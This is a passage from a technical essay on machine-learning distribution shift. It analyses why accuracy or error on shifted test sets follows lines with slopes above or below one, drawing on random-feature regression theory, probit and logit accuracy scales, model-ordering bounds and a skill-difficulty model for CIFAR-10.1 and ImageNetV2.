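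The paper doesn't report slopes, but they can be calculated from its formulas. With two training examples per input dimension (φ = 0.5) and ReLU features, the solution is κ = 1.864. The next table shows the calculation for θ = 0, where the test inputs vary equally in all directions, and for θ = 2.

| | Strong directions (a quarter) | Weak directions (three quarters) | Average of variance × missed share |
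|---|---|---|---|
| Missed share g | 0.082 | 0.446 | |
| Training variance | 3 | 0.333 | I = 0.173 |
| Test variance, hard shift (θ = 0) | 1 | 1 | I* = 0.355 |
| Test variance, easy shift (θ = 2) | 3.857 | 0.048 | I* = 0.095 |

The slopes are then

hard shift: (0.363 + 0.355)/(0.363 + 0.173) = 1.34

easy shift: (0.363 + 0.095)/(0.363 + 0.173) = 0.85.

The nonlinear part of the features moves both slopes closer to one, because ω adds the same amount to the numerator and the denominator. Without ω, the ratio would be I*/I, which is 2.05 for the hard shift and 0.55 for the easy one.

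With a label noise of 0.01, the same formulas give the errors of models of different widths. For comparison, a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1 on all three test sets.

| Features per training example | Original error | Error under the hard shift | Error under the easy shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.183 |
| 11 | 0.091 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Unlimited | 0.073 | 0.182 | 0.026 |

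Between the first two rows, the original error falls by 0.165. The error falls by 0.221 under the hard shift, which is 1.34 times as much, and by 0.141 under the easy shift, which is 0.85 times as much. The gap in error between the hard and the original test set narrows from 0.171 to 0.116.

Tripuraneni and colleagues describe the improvement under a hard shift as "relatively greater". This is true of the absolute reduction in error, but the order reverses for the proportional reduction. The wider model's error is 52% lower under the hard shift, 64% lower on the original distribution and 77% lower under the easy shift.

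### Models that differ in more than width

The line connects models that differ only in width. Its length comes only from the part of the error due to the random draw of features, and that part shrinks as the number of features grows. Image classifiers differ in many other ways, and the theory gives other slopes when something other than width varies.

Suppose the models are infinitely wide and the number of training examples doubles, so that φ falls from 0.5 to 0.25. In the example above, the original error drops from 0.073 to 0.022, the error under the hard shift from 0.182 to 0.060, and the error under the easy shift from 0.026 to 0.006. The slopes are about 2.4 and 0.39, on the same sides of one as the slopes for width but much further from it. The models trained on more data are not on the line through the others. At an original error of 0.022, that line predicts an error of 0.115 under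 the hard shift, almost twice the actual value.

This conflicts with the CIFAR-10 results of Miller and colleagues, in which models trained on less data stayed on the common line. The comparison is indirect because those results are accuracies on the probit scale. Still, this theory explains only the effect of width, and explaining why such different classifiers share one line would also require showing why data and training method have the same effect.

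Varying the ridge penalty can even put the slope on the other side of one. LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, study a linear regression in which the training inputs vary equally along some directions and not at all along the rest. The test inputs do the same for a different set of directions. With ample data, the penalty shrinks every coefficient that the model can learn by a common factor a between 0 and 1. For a target with no preferred direction, working out the averages gives

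original error = (1 − a)² × d + training noise

shifted error = (1 − a)² × c + (d* − c) + test noise.

Here d and d* are the numbers of training and test directions, and c measures how much the two sets overlap, from zero if they are perpendicular to d if they coincide. As the penalty changes, the points follow a line with slope c/d, which is at most one. Test variance in directions absent from the training data adds an error of d* − c, whatever the penalty.

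If d and d* are equal, this shift is hard in the covariance sense, apart from the technical requirement that every training variance be positive, because test variance has moved from directions with training variance to directions with none. But the slope is below one whenever the sets differ. So a hard shift guarantees a slope of at least one for models that differ in width, but not for every group of models.

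LeJeune and colleagues chose this setting after finding a roughly linear trend in a real regression task. They took object detectors of six types, trained on the COCO image collection, and measured the squared error of the predicted box coordinates on COCO and on another collection, VOC. Every detector did worse on VOC. In the second-to-last layer of one detector, 100 of 512 directions accounted for about 96% of the variance on each collection, and the two sets overlapped substantially.

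### Too few features, a ridge penalty and unequal scales

Even among models that differ only in width, the relationship is exactly linear only when there are more features than training examples. With fewer features, κ changes with width, which changes every part of the error. Tripuraneni and colleagues plot an example with a hard shift in which the relationship is clearly curved. A model with very few features predicts little better than chance and has similar errors on both test sets, so the curve must approach the diagonal at that end.

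The other condition, a vanishing ridge penalty, matters less. With a small penalty, the deviations from a straight line are too small to see in an ordinary plot, so the researchers graphed them separately. In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) later proved an upper bound on the deviation for models with more features than training examples, and this bound goes to zero as the penalty does.

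If training and test inputs differ in total variance, the slope also reflects the change of scale. With ReLU features, doubling the test variance in every direction doubles the slope and every error because the targets and predictions both become larger, but the errors relative to the size of the targets stay the same. The effect of scale is more complicated for other nonlinear functions, and with some of them a wider model can have a larger error on the shifted data. Slopes can be compared between shifts only after the inputs are rescaled to the same total variance.

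### Shifts that are neither hard nor easy

The definition gives only a partial order, so some pairs of shifts cannot be compared. A shift counts as hard only if r/λ never rises from the weakest direction to the strongest. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so its covariance matrix has 3,072 directions, and a real shift would have to meet this condition across all of them. In the limit of many dimensions, small exceptions matter little if they affect a vanishing share of the directions, but larger ones leave the shift unclassified.

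Tripuraneni and colleagues give an example in which each of four training variances applies to a quarter of the directions. Two of their shifts rearrange these four variances among the directions.

| Training variance | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test variance, first shift | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Test variance, second shift | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The first shift is hard, since r/λ falls from 6 to 5, 0.5 and 0.07. For the second shift, the ratio falls from 15 to 1 and 0.17 but then rises to 0.4, so the shift is neither hard nor easy. The definition also cannot rank the two shifts against each other, and which one causes the larger error depends on the model's width and nonlinear function.

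The slope for the second shift is still above one. Test variance exceeds training variance only in the weakest directions, equals it in the next group and is lower in the two strongest. I* ≥ I follows from a single change from gain to loss like this one, even if r/λ doesn't fall at every step. Hardness is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a slope of at least one.

Other unclassified shifts do not always change the slope in the same direction. Suppose a shift moves test variance from the middle of the range toward both the weakest and the strongest directions. The added variance in the weak directions raises I*, and the added variance in the strong directions lowers it. Which effect is larger depends on κ, and therefore on the amount of training data and the nonlinear function. The same test inputs can then give a slope above one for one group of models and below one for another.

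For such cases, Tripuraneni and colleagues bound the ratio r/λ between a curve that never rises and a curve that never falls. The averages of these curves, weighted by training variance, limit how far the shifted error can be from the original error, provided the total variances are equal and the label noise is at most ω. These limits are tight when the ratio stays close to one and loose when it varies widely.

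### Hard shifts that lower the error

Models do worse under a hard shift when there is little label noise. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that, for equal total variances, a harder shift never reduces the error if the label noise σ² is at most ω. With more noise, a harder shift can reduce the error.

The paper's example has one training example for every four input dimensions and 16 features per example. A fifth of the directions have variance 4 and the rest 1/4, and the shifts have θ = −2 (hard) and θ = 2 (easy). The label noise is 4, four times the variance of the target. As the penalty approaches zero, the formulas give an error of 1.94 on the original test set, 1.65 under the hard shift and 2.00 under the easy one. With so few examples, the models respond mainly to the high-variance directions and put most of the noise they have fitted there, and the easy shift emphasises those directions.

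The slope for this hard shift is 1.39, even though the test set is not harder for these models. The case is extreme because all three errors are above 1, the error from always predicting zero. A well-chosen ridge penalty removes the anomaly. At infinite width, the lowest achievable error is I* evaluated at the best penalty, and I* never decreases as shifts become harder. But the example shows that the location of the test variance and the sign of the average accuracy change, which go together in linear regression, can disagree. The rule ties the slope to the location of the test variance, and the sign of the accuracy change is only indirect evidence of that location.

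### Measuring the slope without labels

Lee and colleagues found a way to observe the theory's slope in unlabeled data. They study disagreement, which is the average squared difference between two trained models' predictions on the same inputs and can be computed without labels.

If the two models have the same training examples but different random features, their disagreement equals twice the part of the error that depends on width. A shift therefore multiplies this disagreement by exactly (ω + I*)/(ω + I). Plotting disagreement on shifted inputs against disagreement on original inputs for models of different widths gives a line through the origin, with the same slope as the line for errors.

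Disagreement between two models that differ in both training examples and features also follows a line with this slope, but usually with a different intercept. If the models share their random features and differ only in training examples, their disagreement does not follow a line. Earlier experiments with neural networks had suggested that disagreement and error have the same slope and intercept. In this theory, only the slopes match, so disagreement alone would not be enough to determine the error on shifted data.

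Lee and colleagues also tested the slope formula on images. They trained random-feature models on 1,000 examples, with 3,000 to 49,000 features, to separate two groups of images. The first task used two classes from CIFAR-10 and their corrupted versions, such as images with added snow. The second used a smaller version of ImageNet with corruptions such as fog, and the third used tissue slides from two hospitals. For each task, they estimated the two covariance matrices from test images and used them to calculate the slope in advance.

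Disagreement followed a linear trend on all three tasks, broadly as the theory predicts, even though images are not Gaussian and their labels are not linear in the pixels. Errors showed no clear linear trend, especially on the small version of ImageNet and the tissue slides. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a change in how labels relate to inputs, which affects errors but not disagreement.

That explanation also casts doubt on corruptions as examples of the theory. The theory computes the target for a foggy image by applying β to the foggy pixels, but a corruption benchmark keeps the label of the clear original. So the best linear rule for predicting labels from pixels can change, even though no annotator would change an answer. The same problem arises for the greyscale images in the plot by Tripuraneni and colleagues. These experiments support the formula for how a shift changes the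 random-feature part of the error, but they provide much weaker support for a linear trend in the error itself, which is what the rule describes.

### Later extensions of the regression theory

*Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) studies linear models that use the smallest coefficients that fit the training data exactly. It divides the input directions into a few high-variance ones, which carry the signal, and many low-variance ones. A shift multiplies the variance of each group by a separate factor. The part of the error caused by noise shrinks if the shift lowers the variance of at least one group and raises neither, and it grows if the shift raises the variance of at least one group and lowers neither.

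This classification depends on total variance, so it does not settle the case that matters most for the slope, in which one group of directions gains the variance that the other loses. It does show that as the tail spreads over more directions relative to the number of training examples, the tail's variance can increase more without hurting the model's performance. The additional dimensions do not protect against changes in the strong directions, and in the extreme only those changes have any effect.

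Real models also differ in training time. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) derives the error of linear models during stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training a model in small steps. The formulas allow the test covariance to differ from the training covariance, and they reproduce earlier results on covariate shift in a static limit. They could therefore give slopes for a single model at different stages of training, which the width formula does not cover.

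Few studies have examined random-feature regression under distribution shift. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026), which applies these models to financial forecasting, identifies only two earlier articles on how they perform outside the training distribution. It examines changes in the relation between inputs and labels, which it considers at least as important as covariate shift. In tabular social and economic data, missing variables and hidden confounders can make such changes more common than covariate shift. The covariance definition doesn't measure these changes, which can occur even when the inputs have the same distribution as in training.

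### Squared error and classification error

Every slope in the theory of Tripuraneni and colleagues relates squared errors, while the slopes measured on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet relate accuracies. Squared error can fall sharply without any change in accuracy. Suppose a model predicts half the target value for every input, and a classifier uses only the sign of the prediction. The squared error is a quarter of the target's variance, yet every classification is correct. Raising the prediction to nine tenths of the target removes 96% of the squared error and leaves the accuracy at 100%.

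LeJeune and colleagues study both squared error and classification error in linear models with Gaussian inputs. In the limit of many dimensions and training examples, and under certain conditions on the shift, they prove a linear relation between squared error on the original distribution and on the shifted one. For classification error they prove only a monotonic relation, in which a model that does better on the original distribution also does better on the shifted one. The curve depends on the type of model. For one class of shifts, the relation becomes linear after a nonlinear transformation of the classification errors, much like the relation Miller and colleagues found in practice.

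They conclude that the lines in regression come from a change in the directions along which the inputs vary, while those in classification come from a change in the scale of the features. If they are right, the rule for hard and easy shifts does not necessarily apply to accuracies, even where its assumptions about the inputs hold. Tripuraneni and colleagues leave other measures of error, such as the loss in logistic regression, to future work.

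## How the accuracy scale changes the slope

The slopes of 1.69 on CIFAR-10.1 and 0.96 on TopImages are both calculated from percentage accuracies, which cannot exceed 100%. That limit alone can make the line steep for a harder test set and shallow for an easier one, regardless of the directions in which the inputs vary.

### The corner at 100%

A classifier that makes no errors scores 100% on both test sets, which puts it in the top right corner of the plot. Suppose that models head for this corner as they improve. A straight line to the corner from a model with original accuracy p and shifted accuracy s has the slope

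slope = (100 − s)/(100 − p).

The slope is above one on a harder test set, because s is below p, and below one on an easier test set, because s is above p. The weaker model makes more errors on the harder set than on the original, so its accuracy there has further to rise to match a perfect model, which makes no errors on either set.

AlexNet scores 56.5% on ImageNet, 44.0% on MatchedFrequency, 51.3% on Threshold0.7 and 58.2% on TopImages. The lines from these points to the corner, where both accuracies are 100%, have slopes of 1.29, 1.12 and 0.96. The slopes fitted to the 64 networks are 1.11, 1.10 and 0.96. The slopes to the corner are therefore on the correct side of 1 for all three test sets, and they are close to the fitted slopes for Threshold0.7 and TopImages. On MatchedFrequency the fitted line is shallower because it reaches only about 91% when ImageNet accuracy is 100%.

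Wrong labels and ambiguous images can keep models from reaching the corner, where both accuracies are 100%. If 5% of the labels were wrong in each test set, a classifier that was always right would score 95% on both, so the corner would move down the diagonal and the argument would still hold. A difference between the two test sets' accuracy ceilings matters more. AlexNet scores 12.5 points lower on MatchedFrequency than on ImageNet. If the ceiling were also 12.5 points lower, the line from AlexNet to the ceiling would have a slope of one.

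The evidence suggests that the ceilings are similar. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues asked nine graduate students to label the roughly 5% of images in each test set that the fewest models had classified correctly. The students averaged 77% on the original images and 78% on the new ones. Some of these small images are evidently hard for people too, but the new ones do not seem to be harder. The comparison is rough because it includes only 115 new images.

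At the bottom of the plot, a model that guesses at random also falls on the diagonal, scoring about 10% on both versions of CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on both versions of ImageNet. A curve that joins two points on the diagonal has an average slope of one between them, so if it is steeper than that near the top, it must be shallower somewhere lower down.

### From a probit slope to percentage points

The probit scale makes this precise. Write z₁ for the probit of the original accuracy and z₂ for the probit of the shifted accuracy, and suppose that the models lie on the line

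z₂ = u × z₁ + v.

Here u is the slope on the probit scale and v is the intercept. Plotted in percentage points, the same models lie on a curve, and its steepness at any point is the local slope. A small gain in original accuracy raises z₁ by that gain divided by φ(z₁), where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, the height of the bell curve. The line turns the rise in z₁ into a rise u times as large in z₂, and multiplying by φ(z₂) converts it back into accuracy. So

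local slope = u × φ(z₂)/φ(z₁).

The density is highest at zero, which corresponds to an accuracy of 50%, and falls off on both sides. When both accuracies are above 50%, the lower one has the higher density. The ratio is therefore larger than one if the shifted test set is harder.

If u = 1, the formula reduces to

local slope = exp(−v × (z₁ + z₂)/2).

When the mean of the probits z₁ and z₂ is positive, the local slope is above one for a harder test set, where v is negative, and below one for an easier test set, where v is positive. When the mean is negative, both results reverse. The mean is positive exactly when the two accuracies add up to more than 100%, so checking its sign doesn't require converting them to probits.

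The table shows the effect of a ten-point gain in original accuracy for several values of v, with u = 1 throughout.

| v | Original accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Slope in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 (harder) | 70% to 80% | 55.0% to 67.1% | 1.21 |
| +0.4 (easier) | 70% to 80% | 82.2% to 89.3% | 0.70 |
| −2 (much harder) | 70% to 80% | 7.0% to 12.3% | 0.53 |
| −0.4 (harder) | 30% to 40% | 17.8% to 25.7% | 0.79 |
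| +0.4 (easier) | 30% to 40% | 45.0% to 55.8% | 1.08 |

The first two rows show the split between harder and easier test sets, even though both lines have the same slope on the probit scale. In the last two rows, which use the same two shifts with weaker models, the split reverses.

With v = −2, the shift is so severe that even fairly good models have accuracies near zero on the shifted test set, where the differences between them are small. A very hard shift can therefore have a slope well below one, but the slope rises with original accuracy. On the same probit line, a rise in original accuracy from 95% to 99% takes shifted accuracy from 36% to 63%, a slope of 6.7. This effect may partly explain the steep rise on ImageNet-A among models with high original accuracy. It doesn't explain the sharp bend at ResNet-50, because a straight probit line becomes a smooth curve on the linear accuracy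 scale.

The local slope is multiplied by u at every accuracy. For a harder test set with u = 0.8, the slope is above one only where the ratio of the densities exceeds 1.25, which requires the two accuracies to add up to well over 100%.

### The replicated test sets on the probit scale

On CIFAR-10, the random-feature classifier has 85.6% original and 73.1% shifted accuracy, and the best network has 98.4% and 95.5%. The slope between these two models is 1.75 in percentage points. On the probit scale, the classifier's accuracies become 1.06 and 0.62 and the network's become 2.14 and 1.70, which gives a slope of 1.00. For AlexNet and the best network on ImageNetV2, the same conversion lowers the slope from 1.07 to 0.94.

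Two models are too few to estimate a slope reliably, so the next table uses all 34 CIFAR-10 models and all 64 convolutional ImageNet networks. The probit slopes and intercepts are ordinary least-squares fits, calculated from the accuracies that Recht and colleagues list.

| Shifted test set | Slope in percentage points | Probit slope u | Probit intercept v |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.69 | 0.96 | −0.41 |
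| ImageNetV2, MatchedFrequency | 1.11 | 0.97 | −0.33 |
| ImageNetV2, Threshold0.7 | 1.10 | 1.04 | −0.12 |
| ImageNetV2, TopImages | 0.96 | 1.00 | +0.08 |

On the probit scale, all four slopes are within 0.04 of one and no longer separate the three harder test sets from the easier one. Two of the harder sets now have slightly lower slopes than the easier set. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of 0.92 to 1.00 for CIFAR-10.1 and 0.95 to 0.98 for MatchedFrequency. Both intervals are probably too narrow because many of the networks are related.

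CIFAR-10.1 and MatchedFrequency also have almost the same slope on the probit scale, and their intercepts are similar. Their slopes differ so much on the linear scale because the CIFAR-10 models are much closer to 100% accuracy. With the values in the table, the local slope on CIFAR-10.1 is 1.36 at an original accuracy of 84%, 1.72 at 93% and 2.34 at 98%. The published slope of 1.69 is a kind of average over this range. On MatchedFrequency, the local slope is 0.97 at 57%, 1.17 at 76% and 1.28 at 83%. If the same probit line continued to 93%, the local slope there would be 1.57, close to the 1.72 on CIFAR-10.1.

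The scale also explains why the slope between AlexNet and the best network is steeper for top-5 accuracy (1.33) than for top-1 accuracy (1.07). Top-5 accuracies are closer to 100%, which steepens the line in percentage points. On the probit scale, the slope is shallower for top-5 (0.87) than for top-1 (0.94).

Probit fits also depend less on the choice of models. Leaving out AlexNet and the two SqueezeNets, or adding the three Fisher-vector models, moves the MatchedFrequency slope between 0.97 and 1.19 in percentage points, but only between 0.95 and 0.99 on the probit scale. For Threshold0.7, the probit slope is 1.04 in every case. The Fisher-vector models flatten the straight line in percentage points, as expected, because they lie where the two accuracies add up to less than 60%.

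TopImages is an exception. Adding the three Fisher-vector models raises its probit slope from 1.00 to 1.05. The best of them scores 34.2%, while the line through the networks predicts about 38%, and the accuracy scale cannot account for that shortfall.

In this range of accuracies, a harder test set would produce a slope above one in percentage points even if u were exactly one. Such a slope is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed against diminishing returns from reusing a test set. It is more relevant to compare the measured u with one. The values of 0.96 and 0.97 are consistent with slightly diminishing returns, though a change in the images could also lower u by that much.

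The choice of accuracy scale also changes the slopes for question-answering models. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) compares F1 scores on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, with F1 scores on four new test sets. F1 gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the reference answer. In percentage points, the slopes are 0.92, 1.02, 1.19 and 1.36, so three are above one. On the probit scale, they are 0.83, 0.89, 0.84 and 0.95, all below one. The order also changes, because the slope of 1.02 becomes 0.89 while the slope of 1.19 becomes 0.84.

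### The logit and the quality of the fit

The logit scale stretches accuracies near 100% even more than the probit scale does. The step from 90% to 99% is 4.6 times as long as the step from 50% to 59% on the probit scale and 6.6 times as long on the logit scale. When the shifted test set is harder, original accuracies are higher than shifted ones, so the logit scale stretches them more and the slope drops further than on the probit scale.

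Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, report logit slopes of 0.83 for CIFAR-10.1 and 0.92 for ImageNetV2. They used the accuracies from the replication study and added several simple, low-accuracy models for CIFAR-10. Most of the drop from 0.96 to 0.83 seems to come from the scale rather than the added models. A line through only the random-feature classifier and the best network has a slope of 1.00 on the probit scale and 0.88 on the logit scale.

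The same CIFAR-10 comparison can give a slope of 1.69, 0.96 or 0.83, depending on the accuracy scale. The two stretched scales give only a slightly better fit, according to the R² values of Andreassen and colleagues.

| Scale | R², CIFAR-10.1 | R², ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| Probit | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Logit | 0.998 | 0.996 |

There is a clear gap between percentage points and both the probit and logit scales. The gap between probit and logit is too small to tell which is right, although they give different slopes.

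A good probit fit may not mean much by itself. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, fitted lines to 66 of the ImageNet models. A single line in percentage points has an R² of 0.988 and is off by 4.4 points for one model. A probit line has an R² of 0.998 and is off by at most one point. Two straight pieces in percentage points, joined at the sixth-weakest model, fit almost as well as the probit line, with an R² of 0.997.

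Mania and Sra's explanation for the trend does not require any particular scale. Better models correctly classify almost every image that weaker models do. For 76% of the pairs they examined, the weaker model was right and the better one wrong on less than 5% of the images. If the shift also does not change the frequency of the relevant groups of images too much, any three models must lie close to a line. The probit curve runs close to the limit implied by this argument, and Mania and Sra suggest that its excellent fit could be a coincidence.

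The stretched scales also have a lower limit of 0%, but the lower limit for a useful classifier is chance. A model that guesses on CIFAR-10 should score 10% on both test sets, but the probit line above predicts 5% on CIFAR-10.1, and the logit line of Andreassen and colleagues predicts 9%. A slope below one brings the line for a harder test set back toward the diagonal at low accuracies, so slopes may be below one partly because of the floor at chance.

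The conversion does not straighten every trend. In *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), the trend becomes linear for datasets without spurious correlations but stays curved for datasets with them. Spurious correlations are misleading cues, such as a background that usually accompanies one class. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) also reports probit plots that are not necessarily linear. No single slope describes a trend that is curved on every scale.

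### The share of errors removed

Gains can also be measured by the share of errors removed. Between the random-feature classifier and the best network, the error rate falls from 14.4% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.9% to 4.5% on CIFAR-10.1. The network gains more percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 but removes a smaller share of the errors there.

| Shifted test set | Errors removed, original | Errors removed, shifted | Slope in percentage points |
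|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 89% | 83% | 1.75 |
| MatchedFrequency | 61% | 50% | 1.07 |
| Threshold0.7 | 61% | 59% | 1.09 |
| TopImages | 61% | 61% | 0.97 |

The ImageNet rows compare AlexNet with the best network, and each slope in this table is also calculated from two models. If "more than proportional" means that the error rate shrinks by a larger factor on the shifted test set than on the original, the gains on all three harder test sets are less than proportional. On TopImages, the shares of error removed on the original and shifted test sets are almost equal, and the shifted share is slightly larger before rounding. The regression example with two variances showed the same reversal, since the wider model removed the smallest share of error under the hard shift.

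If a line leads exactly to 100% on both test sets, a better model on that line removes the same share of errors on each. For CIFAR-10.1, starting from the random-feature classifier, that line has a slope of 1.87, the ratio of the classifier's error rates (26.9/14.4). At any slope between 1 and 1.87, the better model gains more points on the shifted test set than on the original but removes a smaller share of the errors there.

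### Choosing a scale

Percentage points are the right unit when the number of correct answers matters. If a photo service labels a million shifted images, a twelve-point gain means 120,000 more correct labels, whether accuracy started at 50% or 85%. If people have to find and correct every mistake, the share of errors removed is more informative, because it gives the reduction in their work.

A probit or logit fit is safer than a straight line in percentage points for predicting the accuracy of better models. For a model with 90% accuracy on the original test set, the published straight line for ImageNetV2 predicts 79.7%, while the probit line predicts 81.9%. If that model scored 81.9% on ImageNetV2, it would appear to have more than two points of effective robustness relative to the straight line but none relative to the probit line. Taori and colleagues avoid this by measuring effective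 robustness from a logit fit.

The rule of Tripuraneni and colleagues concerns squared error, so none of these scales is the obvious one for testing it. Squared error also has a limit at zero, but the corner does not produce the slope in their theory. As models widen, their errors approach A and A*, which generally differ from each other and from zero. The rule and the corner are separate explanations that predict the same split for accurate models, and we cannot distinguish them using percentage-point results from the four replicated test sets.

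The two explanations lead to different predictions for weak models on a harder test set. If the limits of the scale are responsible, the slope in percentage points should fall below one when the two accuracies add up to less than 100%. If the rule carried over to accuracy, the slope should remain at least one. The three Fisher-vector models differ only in the number of patterns they use to summarise image patches (16, 64 or 256), which makes them somewhat like the theory's models of different widths. From the smallest to the largest, accuracy rises from 21.2% to 35.1% on ImageNet and from 15.0% to 24.1% on MatchedFrequency. The slope is therefore 0.65, as expected if the limits of the scale are responsible.

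The random-feature classifiers for CIFAR-10 are even closer to the theory. Going from 32,000 to 256,000 features raises accuracy from 83.3% to 84.2% on the original test set and from 67.9% to 69.9% on CIFAR-10.1. The slope is 2.2 in percentage points and about 1.5 on the probit scale, so the choice of scale alone would not explain why it is above 1. But the gain on CIFAR-10.1 amounts to only 40 images, far too few to establish a slope. A better test would need many such models, a wide range of widths and a much larger shifted test set.

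## How the spread of example difficulty changes the slope

Because accuracy is limited to between 0% and 100%, a probit slope near one can become 1.69 or 0.96 in percentage points. Whether the probit slope itself is near one, higher or lower depends on which images the better models get right and the weaker ones get wrong.

### Images that separate the models

Suppose that researchers test a group of models and sort the images into three kinds. Every model gets some images right and every model gets some wrong. The rest are contested, meaning that better models get more of them right. If a model gets a fraction f of the contested images right, then

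original accuracy = share that all get right + contested share × f.

Now suppose that the contested images behave alike in both test sets, so that each model has the same f on the shifted set. Shifted accuracy then follows the same formula with the shifted set's shares, and

slope = contested share in the shifted set ÷ contested share in the original set.

The table gives hypothetical examples on the percentage-point scale. For simplicity, the weakest model gets none of the contested images right and the best model gets all of them.

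| Test set | All models right | Contested | All models wrong | Weakest model | Best model | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% | 80% | |
| Harder, fewer contested | 45% | 20% | 35% | 45% | 65% | 0.67 |
| Harder, more contested | 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 70% | 1.33 |
| Severe corruption | 5% | 15% | 80% | 5% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Easier, fewer contested | 70% | 20% | 10% | 70% | 90% | 0.67 |

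If a shift makes all models fail on images they all used to get right, the line moves down but its slope stays the same. The slope rises when images that all models got right become ones that only some get right, which may be the main effect of a mild corruption. It falls when images that only some models got right become ones that all get wrong, which may be the main effect of a severe corruption. The average drop and the slope can therefore be unrelated, as Vendrow and colleagues found for generated images.

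In the special case of the corner at 100%, the best model makes almost no errors on either test set. There are then hardly any images that every model gets wrong, so the contested share is the weakest model's error rate. Any shift that makes the weakest model worse therefore increases the contested share and pushes the slope above one.

The assumption that contested images behave alike is strong. On ImageNet-A, almost all the contested images distinguish only among models stronger than ResNet-50, so the trend there bends instead of following one line.

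### When the points must lie near a line

Mania and Sra turn this kind of reasoning into a theorem about any three models. A better model "dominates" a weaker one if it correctly classifies every image that the weaker one gets right. A group of models is ordered if this holds for every pair.

In an ordered group of three models, the contested images are those that only the weakest model gets wrong and those that only the best model gets right. If the shift makes both kinds more common by the same factor and creates no reversals, the three points lie on a line whose slope is that factor. If the factors differ, the points no longer lie on a line.

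The theorem limits how unequal the growth can be. Three models can be right or wrong on an image in eight combinations. Mania and Sra ignore the cases in which all three are right or all three are wrong, since changes in those shares move all three points up or down equally. For each of the other six combinations, they require

(1 − δ₁) × original share − ν₁ ≤ shifted share ≤ (1 + δ₂) × original share + ν₂.

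If the group is ordered, the middle model's vertical distance from the line through the other two is then at most

(δ₁ + δ₂) × ab/(a + b) + a few multiples of ν₁ and ν₂,

where a and b are the gaps in original accuracy between neighbouring models.

Every combination of the 66 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2 satisfies the condition with δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008. With these values, if three ordered models have original accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, the middle one lies within 5.5 points of the line.

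This guarantee requires both conditions. Mania and Sra construct an ordered group with these accuracies that scores 50%, 90% and 90% after a large shift. They also construct three models with independent errors that score 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6% under a shift no larger than the one to ImageNetV2, which puts the second model 16.3 points below the line.

Real models are only approximately ordered. In some pairs of ImageNet models, the weaker model is right and the better one wrong on almost 9% of the images. Allowing this on up to 5% of the images raises the bound for the three accuracies above from 5.5 to 8.4 points. Placing the line between the points halves the largest deviation.

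Apart from the small ν terms, the theorem limits the slope between two ordered models to between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂, but it does not determine whether the slope is above or below one. For ImageNetV2, the limits are 0.69 and 1.38. A narrower range of 1.00 to 1.25 covers 95% of the combinations and includes the measured slope of 1.11. On CIFAR-10.1, a growth factor of up to 1.8 is enough for most combinations that cover at least 3% of the original images, which is consistent with the slope of 1.69. But these factors come from the same predictions as the slopes, so they describe the slopes without explaining them. An explanation would have to show why the shift made contested images more common.

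### A model of skill and difficulty

Recht and colleagues offer a possible reason. In their model, each image has a difficulty t and each classifier has a skill s, both single numbers. The classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − t). This probability is 50% when skill equals difficulty, 84% when skill is one unit higher, and 16% when it is one unit lower. Difficulty is normally distributed across a test set, with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

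Accuracy is the average of Φ(s − t) over all images. Since Φ(s − t) is the probability that a standard normal draw e falls below s − t, the classifier is right whenever t + e is less than s. The sum t + e is also normal, with average μ and variance σ² + 1. Therefore

accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

Let μ₁ and σ₁ describe the original test set and μ₂ and σ₂ the shifted one. The probits of the two accuracies are

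z₁ = (s − μ₁)/√(σ₁² + 1)

z₂ = (s − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1).

Eliminating s gives the line z₂ = u × z₁ + v, with

u = √((σ₁² + 1)/(σ₂² + 1))

v = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1).

The spread of example difficulty sets the slope, and average difficulty affects only the intercept. If the spread is 1 on the original test set, a spread of 2 on the shifted data gives a probit slope of √(2/5), or 0.63, and a spread of 0.5 gives √(2/1.25), or 1.26.

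The next table applies this to two classifiers with skills of 1 and 2. The original test set has an average difficulty of 0 and a spread of 1, and each shifted set has an average difficulty of 0.5.

| Spread of the shifted set | Weaker model (originally 76.0%) | Better model (originally 92.1%) | Probit slope | Slope in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.8% | 74.9% | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 63.8% | 85.6% | 1.00 | 1.35 |
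| 0.5 | 67.3% | 91.0% | 1.26 | 1.47 |

A small gain in skill mostly affects images whose difficulty is close to the classifier's skill. If difficulty varies widely, many images are far too easy or far too hard for the gain to change the result. If it varies little and the classifiers' skills are near the average difficulty, the gain can change the result on most images. The probit slope cannot exceed √(σ₁² + 1), the value it reaches when all shifted images are equally difficult. For an original spread of 1, this limit is 1.41.

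In this model, the rebuilt test sets are harder almost entirely because their average difficulty is higher. The fitted probit slopes are all within 0.04 of one, which implies that σ² + 1 changed by less than 10% in every case.

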